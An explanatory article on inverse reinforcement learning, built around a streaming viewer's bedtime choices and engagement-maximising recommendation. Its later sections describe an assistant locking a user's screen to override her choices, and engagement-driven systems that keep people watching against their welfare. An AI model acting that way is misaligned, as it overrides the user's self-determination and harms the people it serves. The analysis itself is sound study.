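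Perfectly optimal behaviour provides less information. It shows which actions are best in each state but usually not how bad the others are. If the viewer never stayed up late, her log wouldn't show whether a late night would be a small nuisance or a disaster. Optimal behaviour is enough to find the best policy, but not to compare two imperfect ones. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so a designer may need a ranking of all policies.

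With comparisons, too, a rater who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. If a rater always picks the better of two clips, the designer learns only their order. Knowing that she ranks a drama above a comedy and a comedy above a documentary doesn't show whether she would swap the comedy for an even chance of the drama or the documentary. If her mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule, however, the designer can infer from their frequency how far apart the options are in value. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind, with clips of every length, would leave only the rewards for impossible steps undetermined. The result relies heavily on the mistakes following exactly that rule.

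The ambiguity becomes serious when circumstances change. In the toy version of the viewer's week, running late earned 3 when she was rested and 1 when she was tired, while stopping early earned 2 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, potentials of 20 for rested and 18 for tired turn this into a much simpler reward, which is the same whether she is rested or tired. On a rested evening, for example, running late becomes 3 + 0.9 × 18 − 20 = −0.8, and stopping early becomes 2 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 0.

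In the original reward, the viewer enjoys late nights but dislikes the tiredness that follows, whereas in the new one she dislikes the late nights themselves. At b = 1, both predict that she will stop early 69% of the time, whether rested or tired. But if she goes on holiday, has no alarm and can stay up without being tired the next day, the original reward favours running late, by 3 to 2. The new one still favours stopping early, because it subtracts 0.8 for a late night even if she wakes up rested, a combination that never appeared in the data. The two also differ if the discount factor falls below 0.5, when only the original reward switches to favouring late nights.

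Skalse and Abate prove that after any change to the consequences of actions, however small, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour disagree about the new circumstances as much as any two rewards can. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. These results limit one of the main attractions of IRL, which is that a reward function, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, compactly summarises someone's preferences and remains useful when the agent or its surroundings differ slightly.

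The theorems concern the worst case among all conceivable rewards, but designers rarely search all of them. Ziebart and colleagues allowed only weighted sums of 22 road features, so their model could not give a particular street an arbitrary reward. If such a restriction is right, the learned reward may well apply to new roads, but the designer has to justify the restriction with something other than its fit to the data.

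### Choosing what to observe

More of the same data can't resolve these ambiguities, so the designer needs different data. In the cafe example, suppose the two explanations start out equally likely and b is 1. The man has a 73% chance of taking the new road under the first explanation and a 2% chance under the second. If he takes it once, the probability of the first explanation rises from 50% to 98%.

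*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general version for people who follow the maximum-entropy model. Observing them pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolves the ambiguity. An agent could also collect such evidence while it works. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that performs a series of tasks for someone and gets a demonstration whenever it chooses worse than that person would have.

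Demonstrations take people's time, so it helps to choose carefully which environments to request them in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with two phases. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks whichever environment would reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward. In simulations, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. With 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100.

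In many of the mazes it picked, walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. An evening when nothing the viewer likes is on could be informative in the same way.

Choosing the environments brought no advantage when they all revealed the same things about the reward. Villin and colleagues also prove that if none of the available environments reveals some aspect of the reward, the learned reward can remain wrong about it, however many demonstrations the learner collects. Their experts were simulated and followed the assumed choice model with a known consistency parameter, so the advantage could be smaller with real people.

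To distinguish between the two explanations of the viewer's early nights, we need data on evenings when she has no alarm set for the next morning. Fridays would work if the service stopped promoting thrillers on them. We could also use evenings during a holiday, or ask her to plan an evening for an imaginary one. If she stays up late when she can sleep in, she probably likes late nights and dislikes being tired.

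### Keeping every reward that fits

A designer who can't get better data can report the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several demonstrators who all choose imperfectly. The designer states how far each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible result. A reward function stays in the set only if every demonstrator's shortfall under it is within the stated limit.

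Suppose two friends plan evenings for the viewer. The rewards for a drama, a documentary and an early night add up to 1, and the designer assumes that each friend picks an option whose reward is within 0.1 of the highest. One friend always chooses the drama and the other always chooses the early night. The rewards for those two options can then differ by at most 0.1, and the documentary's reward can't exceed either of them by more than 0.1. The designer couldn't have inferred all of this from one friend's choices alone.

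Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink towards the rewards that make ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to ideal, provided the demonstrators' choices together rule out every badly wrong reward. They also construct cases in which the error of maximum-entropy and ranking methods stays fixed while the error of the feasible set shrinks towards zero. Fitting by likelihood tends to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is a shared mistake.

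These guarantees hold only if the stated margins are wide enough. If the designer trusts a friend too much, the set excludes the true reward, so someone has to judge how much trust is right. The set also still contains useless rewards. For example, a reward that gives a third to each kind of evening satisfies every constraint. Kim and colleagues therefore add steps to choose a reward that separates the demonstrators' behaviour from worse behaviour.

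### Choosing one reward by a stated rule

Economists usually fix the reward of some options in advance, a step called normalisation, and calculate the rest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this approach into a method that needs only standard tools. The method starts with the logarithm of how often a person takes each action, which is itself a reward that explains their behaviour under the maximum-entropy model. For a viewer who stops early 69% of the time, the reward is ln 0.69 = −0.37 for stopping early and ln 0.31 = −1.17 for running late.

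This reward merely restates her habits, but it differs from every other reward that fits only by potential shaping. The designer can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict how likely the person is to take each action in each state, and take logarithms.
2. Fix the reward of a reference action in every state, for example by setting "stop early" to zero.
3. Use regression to solve a Bellman equation for the action values, with those logarithms minus the fixed rewards as the reward and the reference action as the policy.
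4. In each state, subtract the reference action's value from every other action's value, and add the fixed reward back.

If stopping early is worth 0 whether the viewer is rested or tired, running late comes out at −0.8 in both states. If stopping early is worth 2 when she is rested and 0 when she is tired, running late comes out at 3 when she is rested and 1 when she is tired, as in the original toy table. Late nights can therefore look harmful or pleasant from the same log, depending on what the designer assumed about early ones. Her own morning ratings of early nights would be a better basis for that assumption than convenience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* similarly suggests using separately recorded outcomes, such as those of patients under standard care.

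The choice matters if the designer wants to change the circumstances or the discount factor, or to interpret the numbers as a measure of what is good for the principal. It doesn't affect comparisons between policies in unchanged circumstances, and even the raw logarithms are enough for those.

### When beliefs are unknown too

A designer who knew a person's reward function exactly might still fail to predict their choices, because choices also depend on what the person thinks will happen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for AI systems whose goals are known but whose models of the world are not. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how often each succeeds in patients whose blood pressure has improved and in patients whose blood pressure has not. It then has to choose for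 patients who also take another drug, which always improves their blood pressure.

Two accounts of cause and effect fit everything the AI has learned. Under one, the first treatment will now succeed in 20% of patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the first will succeed in 80% and the second in 40%. An observer who doesn't know which account the AI uses can't tell which treatment it will choose.

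Bellot and colleagues derive a test for whether past behaviour at least rules out some choices in the new situation. The test is easier to pass if the new condition was already common in the old data. The theorem behind it assumes an agent that picks the best action according to its own causal model, so it would apply to people only to the extent that they do the same.

This complicates the last step of IRL, in which the designer checks predictions in a new setting. If the viewer stays up later on holiday than predicted, the designer may have overestimated how much she minds losing sleep, or she may have misjudged how long an episode lasts. If she stops earlier once she can see when the episode will end, her misjudgement was at least part of the reason she stayed up late.

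## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

The viewer picks a video over a book on 80% of evenings. Under the Boltzmann rule, the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.8 / 0.2) / b, where b is the consistency parameter, so the gap the designer infers depends on b.

| Value of b | What it assumes about her | Reward of video minus reward of book |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her choices follow her rewards loosely | 1.39 |
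| 2 | Her choices follow her rewards more closely | 0.69 |
| −1 | She tends to pick what is worse for her | −1.39 |

All three values of b predict the same 80%, so another year of data on her evenings would not show which is right. She likes video better if b is 1 or 2, but would be better off with the book if b is −1. Nobody would assume a negative b for all of a person's choices, but it fits some habits. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

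### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's skill, reasoning and bias. In symbols, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The designer observes the policy and wants to recover R, which takes some knowledge of p. The proof is short:

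1. Let π be the viewer's policy. Suppose the designer knows it perfectly, including what she would do in situations that have never come up.
2. Pick any reward function R, for example one that values only sleep.
3. Define p as the planner that returns π whatever the reward function is.
4. Then p(R) = π, so this planner and this reward together predict everything she does.

R could be anything, so her behaviour can't rule out any reward function. The planner is absurd, but nothing in the data excludes it. Observing a person in new environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains when she chooses rationally, but it can't help here, because the first step already includes her behaviour in every environment. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem either, because her answers are part of her behaviour, and we can't believe them without assuming something about how they relate to what she wants.

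Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her late nights |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She doesn't care either way |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Each one is exactly what she wants |
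| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Each one is the worst thing she could have done |

An assistant built on the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything. One built on the greedy pair would reinforce all her habits, and one built on the anti-greedy pair would work against all of them.

An agent that doesn't know which reward is right can't guarantee low regret by being cautious. Its regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the assistant must choose between a film and bed for the viewer, and each could be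 worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, when it picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin cuts the expected regret to 1 in that case, but no strategy can guarantee less. The bound holds because the agent's regrets under any reward function and its exact opposite add up to the gap between the best policy and the worst, so at least one of them is half that gap or more.

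This is a worst case over all conceivable rewards, so a designer with good grounds for ruling most of them out can do much better.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argue as follows:

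1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. "Return 1 if this is what she would do, otherwise 0" is enough to define the greedy pair's reward. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
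3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, also takes very little code. Any sensible account of the viewer therefore has an opposite that is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour.
4. A sensible account has to record which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. That information isn't in the policy, so the sensible account is probably longer than the degenerate ones.

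Armstrong and Mindermann support the last step with examples and call it a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the viewer wants from the opposite.

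The argument also holds only if the programming language is reasonable, since someone could design one in which the right answer has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures, such as adding the program's running time or requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex, and expect similar tricks to defeat them.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. They are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One example is the Boltzmann rule with a positive b, which assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Another is that if someone regrets a choice the next morning, it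 was a mistake. The theorem doesn't show that such assumptions are arbitrary, or that a designer needs many of them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data.

It might also help to have data about how someone decides, not just what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with an excellent hand and calling Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging her chances from her cards. Or she may be trying to seduce him and want him to win, and have called because his confidence convinced her that he has a better hand. Her call fits both explanations. An observer could tell them apart by inspecting how she reached her decision, but only if they knew what each part of that process meant, which is difficult with a human brain.

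A designer can get normative assumptions from other people by showing them how the viewer spent a week of evenings and asking which choices look like mistakes. Their answers will depend partly on who they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Asking the viewer instead isn't fully reliable either, because people are partly blind to their own biases and judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

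Researchers can also measure people's errors in tasks where the goal is known. Suppose the viewer plays a game for points and picks the better of two options 80% of the time when it is worth 1 point more. That implies a b of 1.39. If the same b applies to her evening choices, video is worth exactly 1 game point more to her than a book. The method assumes that she really wanted the points and that she makes the same kinds of errors in the evening as in the game.

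Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried a more general version in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate a simulated person's planner on tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in new tasks. When no rewards were known, they started with a network that planned almost rationally and let it adapt to the behaviour. This starting point assumes that people are close to rational, which excludes the anti-greedy planner. The approach had serious practical problems, partly because a learned planner is less accurate than an exact one.

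Some researchers instead treat apparent biases as sensible ways to use limited brainpower, given the environments in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach is extremely hard to apply and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

### Preferences that change as the moment approaches

A designer who already knows which mistake to look for can build it into the choice model. One well-studied example is time inconsistency, where a person makes plans and later abandons them even though they have learned nothing new.

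Suppose the viewer multiplies each reward by 1 / (1 + delay), a form of hyperbolic discounting. She can get a reward of 6 from watching another episode now, or 10 from feeling rested one step later.

| When she compares them | Episode | Rest | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the episode is available | 6 / 1 = 6 | 10 / 2 = 5 | Episode |
| One step earlier | 6 / 2 = 3 | 10 / 3 = 3.33 | Rest |
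| Two steps earlier | 6 / 3 = 2 | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | Rest |

She changes her mind half a step before the episode becomes available. This can't happen with an ordinary discount factor, because delaying both rewards by one step multiplies their values by the same number. With a factor of 0.9, she would compare 6 with 9 when the episode was available and 5.4 with 8.1 a step earlier, and would choose rest both times.

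A designer who assumes an ordinary discount factor will therefore underestimate how much she values rest. If she always takes the episode and the designer assumes a factor of 0.9, the designer will conclude that rest is worth at most 6 / 0.9 = 6.67 to her, when it is actually worth 10. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't correct this, because she makes the same choice every night.

Evans and colleagues model two kinds of time-inconsistent people. A naive person expects to stick to the plan, while a sophisticated person foresees giving in and takes precautions. In their example, Alice is naive and sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour suggests that doughnuts tempt her but she would rather not eat one, since otherwise she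 would have no reason to go the longer way. The viewer might reveal the same conflict by leaving the remote control in another room.

The model gives an action at delay d the value

value(s, a, d) = r(s,a) / (1 + k × d) + expected value(s′, a′, d + 1)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. The two types differ in how they predict the next action, a′. A naive person predicts it as if their future self would still apply the discount for delay d + 1. A sophisticated person knows that the future self will treat that moment as the present, with a delay of zero. The designer can then use Bayesian inference to estimate the person's rewards, beliefs, type, k and consistency together.

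### Do people reason this way about each other?

Evans and colleagues tested the model by comparing its conclusions with those of people who saw the same routes on a map.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route. They knew that the traveller had accurate information, and two earlier trips had suggested that she liked the vegetarian cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3 and found temptation the most plausible, judging that Alice had given in to it and Beth had avoided it.

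The second experiment removed the earlier trips and the guarantee of accurate information. Participants, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, wrote their own explanations. They now mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known about a nearer doughnut shop, or Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest in each case.

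In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, and 54% of participants also thought the person preferred it. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and attributed the cafe visit to noise.

With 50 participants, 54% is indistinguishable from an even split, so this is weak evidence that people recognize when the traveller buys doughnuts despite preferring something else. It is better evidence that many don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most. The experiments also tested whether the model's inferences matched the judgments of onlookers, who may be wrong about the traveller. Evans and colleagues say researchers need a better standard.

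### Which self the agent should serve

The model can estimate that rest is worth 10 to the viewer and an episode 6, but concluding that the assistant should get her to bed requires a normative assumption. Evans and colleagues make one by treating the undiscounted rewards as what a person really prefers, which favours the self who plans. Models of media use that divide a person into an impulsive and a reflective system rely on a corresponding assumption.

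There are good reasons to side with the planning self. It compares the two options in advance, so it is less influenced by one of them being closer. If the viewer also pays to restrict her later choices, she is siding with her planning self. But the planning self can be wrong too. At dinner she may underestimate how much she will need to unwind, and by ten o'clock she can judge that better. Someone who always followed her plans might live very dutifully but enjoy little of her life.

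Even a setting that the viewer controls has to favour either her earlier plan or what she wants in the moment. If she can cancel her eleven o'clock stop instantly, she can override the plan whenever she wants another episode, whereas if cancelling takes effect the next evening, the plan holds for that night. A designer could let her choose between these two versions, but should ask well before the episode is available, and preferably again on a morning after the stop has annoyed her.

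An accurate model of the viewer's mistakes also makes it more rewarding for an agent to override her. In the example, leaving her alone yields 6 and locking the screen yields 10, so an agent that maximises undiscounted reward would lock it. If the designer has overestimated the value of rest, and it is worth only 5, the lock makes the viewer worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that if a person is not fully rational, an agent that can control their behaviour scores higher by doing so. They note that their formalism doesn't capture self-determination, so the designer has to protect it separately.

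### How wrong the choice model can be

Every model of how people choose is wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors lead to wrong conclusions about what people want. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who has unlimited data but assumes one choice model when the person follows another. They call the designer's model robust to this error if every reward function it could lead to is equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent in the strict sense if they give the same ranking of all policies, and in a looser sense if they have the same best policies.

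| Choice model the designer assumes | Errors it tolerates under the strict test | Errors it tolerates under the looser test |
|---|---|---|
| People always choose optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | A wrong value of b | Any behaviour in which the best action is always the most frequent one |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on varied behaviour | Some others that are hard to describe simply |

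The Boltzmann rule therefore works well when the viewer's errors are careless. Even if she makes many of them, the designer will find the right policy as long as the viewer chooses the best action more often than any other in each situation. The rule fails when a strong temptation makes a worse action her most frequent choice. If stopping early is best for her but she watches until late on 60% of evenings, the designer will conclude that watching until late is best.

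Under the strict test, the designer's value for b can be wrong only if it is off by the same factor in every situation. Suppose a viewer is alert at eight o'clock, when her b is 2, and prefers a drama to a documentary by 1. At eleven she is tired, her b is 0.5, and she prefers bed to another episode by 1.5. She will pick the drama 88% of the time and bed 68% of the time. A designer who assumes that b is 1 at both times will estimate the gaps at 2 and 0.75, and wrongly conclude that the choice of programme matters more to her than her bedtime.

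None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate later proved that even a small error of this kind can do a great deal of harm, though in 2023 they had expected it to do only a little. Suppose the viewer's discount factor is 0.89 and the designer assumes 0.90. Potential shaping can alter any reward function that fits her behaviour, here with a potential of 1,000 when she is tired and 0 when she is rested. This adds 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 to the reward for an evening that leaves her tired and subtracts 1,000 from the next evening's. At a factor of 0.90 the loss counts as 900, so the two changes cancel and the designer can't rule out the altered reward. At her real factor the loss counts as only 890, so the altered reward overvalues every evening that leaves her tired by 10, while the real rewards in the toy version of her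 week ran from 0 to 3.

Restricting the possible rewards can again help. In an example from Skalse and Abate, only one kind of step has any reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But a person who discounts by 1 / (1 + delay) has no single discount factor, so a standard model, which assumes one, will always get their discounting wrong.

Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also reverse the conclusion when someone is almost indifferent. If the viewer picks the drama 51% of the time but the log records 49%, the estimated gap at b = 1 changes from +0.04 to −0.04. This matters less in practice, because she likes the two programmes about equally and loses little if she gets the wrong one.

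More accurate models of how people choose seem to help in inferring what they want. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

### People who are still learning

Most choice models assume that a person's policy stays the same. In her first month with the service, however, the viewer makes some of her choices to find out which genres she likes.

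*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning, from their actions alone. It first assumes a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can do almost as well as this learner by predicting that the learner's latest choice is the best one. But the observer can't learn how the other options compare, which is also true when watching someone who always chooses optimally.

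The observer can infer more if the person follows the Boltzmann rule and their estimates of the rewards become accurate with experience. To estimate each option's reward, the observer takes the logarithm of how often the person has chosen it, subtracts the average logarithm across the options and divides by b. Suppose the viewer has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With b = 1 and rewards that add up to zero, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early experiments distort these figures, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough. The proof assumes that the observer knows b and that she eventually learns what is good for her, so it doesn't cover a temptation that she never overcomes.

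The earlier paper *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated a learner on a small grid and an observer trying to infer the learner's reward function. The observer started with 25 possible reward functions and gave each a 4% probability. After 181 attempts by the learner, an observer who assumed the learner followed a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. Observers who modelled the learning usually did much better, even if they had some of its details wrong.

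The choices people make while learning can even reveal preferences that their later choices don't. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, two buttons each produce an apple or a banana with equal chance. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. Similarly, if the viewer tries one documentary and never plays another, a designer can learn more from that sequence than from the documentary's tiny share of her log. A designer who can't model learning should at least give less weight to the early data, which misled the simulated observers most.

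### People who look ahead unevenly

People also plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* with a single reward function and several policies, each trained to look a different number of steps ahead. Another component sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game.

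| | Road crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted correctly, standard method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Actions predicted correctly, with varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Actions predicted correctly by copying behaviour, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Correlation between the two methods' rewards | about 0.75 | 0.86 |

The new model predicted behaviour considerably better than the standard method but inferred much the same rewards. On the overtaking task, the two methods' rewards were about as similar as the rewards from two training runs of the same method. Most of the improvement in prediction therefore came from a better model of how people plan. Simply copying people's behaviour, which involves inferring no reward, gave the best predictions.

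The split between wanting and planning is clearest in the crossing task. The learned reward favoured moving forward over standing still in all ten situations Kim and colleagues compared, although participants stood still more often in six of them. Under the model, people wanted to cross and waited because of how they planned. That is plausible at a busy road, but the experiment didn't test it, for example by asking the participants.

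### Using only the choices that agree

Economists have tried to judge people's welfare without first deciding how those people think. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice by the options available and by "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or the wording, which may affect the choice but shouldn't affect which option is better. They call x unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

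Suppose the viewer can choose an early night, one episode or three. At dinner she prefers them in that order. At ten o'clock she prefers one episode to three, and three to an early night. She never picks three episodes when she could have one, so one is unambiguously better than three. Her choices between an early night and one episode conflict, so the criterion doesn't rank them. An assistant that followed it would stop the third episode from starting automatically, but would have no guidance about whether to stop the first.

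This rule is cautious and doesn't require the designer to assume a planner. But it gives the least guidance when a person's choices conflict most, which is when the designer most needs it. If the viewer had chosen three episodes over one even once, perhaps by pressing the wrong button, the rule wouldn't rank any option above another.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst discard choices when other evidence shows that something went wrong, such as the person misunderstanding the options. If the designer discards the viewer's ten o'clock choices, her dinner choices rank all three options. But the designer must also show that the viewer was mistaken at ten and didn't just want something different, which again requires a normative assumption.

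In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the search for error-free preferences. In their view, much of behavioural welfare economics imagines a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Removing the distortions would then reveal consistent preferences. They argue that psychology gives no reason to expect this. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer may still feel more like cake when it is at the front. That isn't an error of reasoning, so correcting such errors wouldn't reveal which one they "really" prefer.

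If that is right, the designer's problem is harder than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. The theorem shows that designers can't identify a person's reward function from behaviour, but Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always a single reward function to identify. Tan and colleagues' view that people construct their preferences in a particular setting supports this doubt.

The assistant can still correct mistakes about facts, such as the length of an episode, without assuming an inner agent. But more information won't resolve the conflict between what the viewer wants at dinner and what she wants at ten o'clock. Sugden has argued elsewhere that economists should judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people, not by how well they satisfy hidden preferences. An assistant built on that principle would offer the viewer a way to stop at eleven and a way to keep watching,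 and would protect her from temptation only if she asked it to.

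## Using engagement or approval as a stand-in for welfare

Most deployed systems skip the inferences of the last two sections. They record engagement (clicks, replies, minutes watched) or approval (likes, thumbs-up ratings) and choose whatever they predict will increase it. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement with each one, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). An assistant built this way would pick whatever keeps the viewer watching longest. Longer viewing lets a company sell more advertising, but a company that wanted only to make her happy might build the same assistant, because viewing time is the data it has.

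### A model of "just one more"

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study that well-meaning company. In their model, two systems share control of a person's viewing. The impulsive system reacts to the item that has just finished, and with probability p it starts another before the person has thought about stopping. They call p the content's "moreishness". The reflective system looks ahead and decides whether to open the service at all, and whether to continue whenever the impulsive system doesn't act. Each item is worth v on average while the person is still interested, and after each item they stay interested with probability q. For every item they watch, the person gives up W, the value they would have gained by spending the time on something else.

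Suppose the assistant shows the viewer short clips in bed. Her session has two parts:

1. While she is interested, she watches willingly. She sees one clip for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number is 1 + q + q² + ... = 1/(1 − q), and each clip leaves her better off by v − W.
2. Once her interest has gone, she wants to stop, but the impulsive system carries her into another clip with probability p, a further one with probability p², and so on. The expected number is p + p² + ... = p/(1 − p). These clips give her nothing and cost her W each.

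Adding the two parts gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net utility would be negative, the reflective system keeps her off the service, and both quantities are zero. The company can observe the length of her sessions but not their utility. W is 1 throughout the table.

| Version of the service | p | q | v | Session length | Net utility |
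|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish | 2/3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Padded | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1.2 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Very moreish | 3/4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 (8 if she stayed) | 0 (−0.5 if she stayed) |

Three of the changes raise engagement from 6 clips to 7. One makes her better off and the other two make her worse off, but the company can't tell them apart from session lengths. The padded version could be a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever maximising engagement fails to maximise utility, the content that maximises engagement is either more moreish than the content that maximises utility or, like the padded series, holds people's interest for longer with items of lower value.

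If the company keeps raising p from its original value, sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.71, so every experiment up to that point would look like a success. By then, sessions average 7.5 clips and her net utility has fallen to zero. Any further increase makes her quit.

Moreishness can also come with enjoyment. Suppose more tempting clips are also better, so that v equals 1.5 + 0.8 × p, while q stays at 0.8. Her utility then rises from 2.5 at p = 0 to 3.5 at p = 0.5, and engagement rises with it. Above p = 0.5, engagement keeps growing while utility falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.86 and sessions average 11 clips. A company that removed everything tempting would also serve her worse than one that kept p at 0.5.

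The model treats the reflective system's preferences as the measure of the viewer's welfare. It also assumes that she can predict how much she will enjoy a visit, including the part she can't control. If she thinks p is 1/2 when it is really 3/4, she expects to gain 1.5 from each visit but loses 0.5, and she may keep coming back.

### Data that tell the cases apart

The company could ask people how long they wanted to watch. In the more moreish version, the viewer wanted 5 clips and watched 7, while in the version that stays interesting she wanted 6 and watched 7. The gap between the two numbers is p/(1 − p), so it measures moreishness directly. It can't be used to detect padding, because she also wanted 6 clips in the padded version. The company also shouldn't simply minimise the gap, because a service that nobody opens has no gap.

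Asking people how satisfied they are after a session would catch both faults if the company compares average satisfaction between versions. Comparing long and short sessions within one version can mislead. By the formulas of Kleinberg and colleagues, 20-clip sessions in the more moreish version give the viewer an average net utility of 3.3, while 5-clip sessions give her almost none, because her very long sessions are mostly ones in which she stayed interested. A company seeing this pattern might conclude that longer sessions are better for her and make the clips even more tempting.

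Behaviour outside the session is informative too. Suppose half the users are like her and the other half have better things to do (W = 1.2). Everyone uses the original version. In the more moreish version, the busier half would lose 0.9 per visit, so they leave. Average session length is then 7 among the remaining users but 3.5 across all the original users. In the version that stays interesting, nobody leaves and both averages are 7. The company should therefore count active users and total viewing as well as session length.

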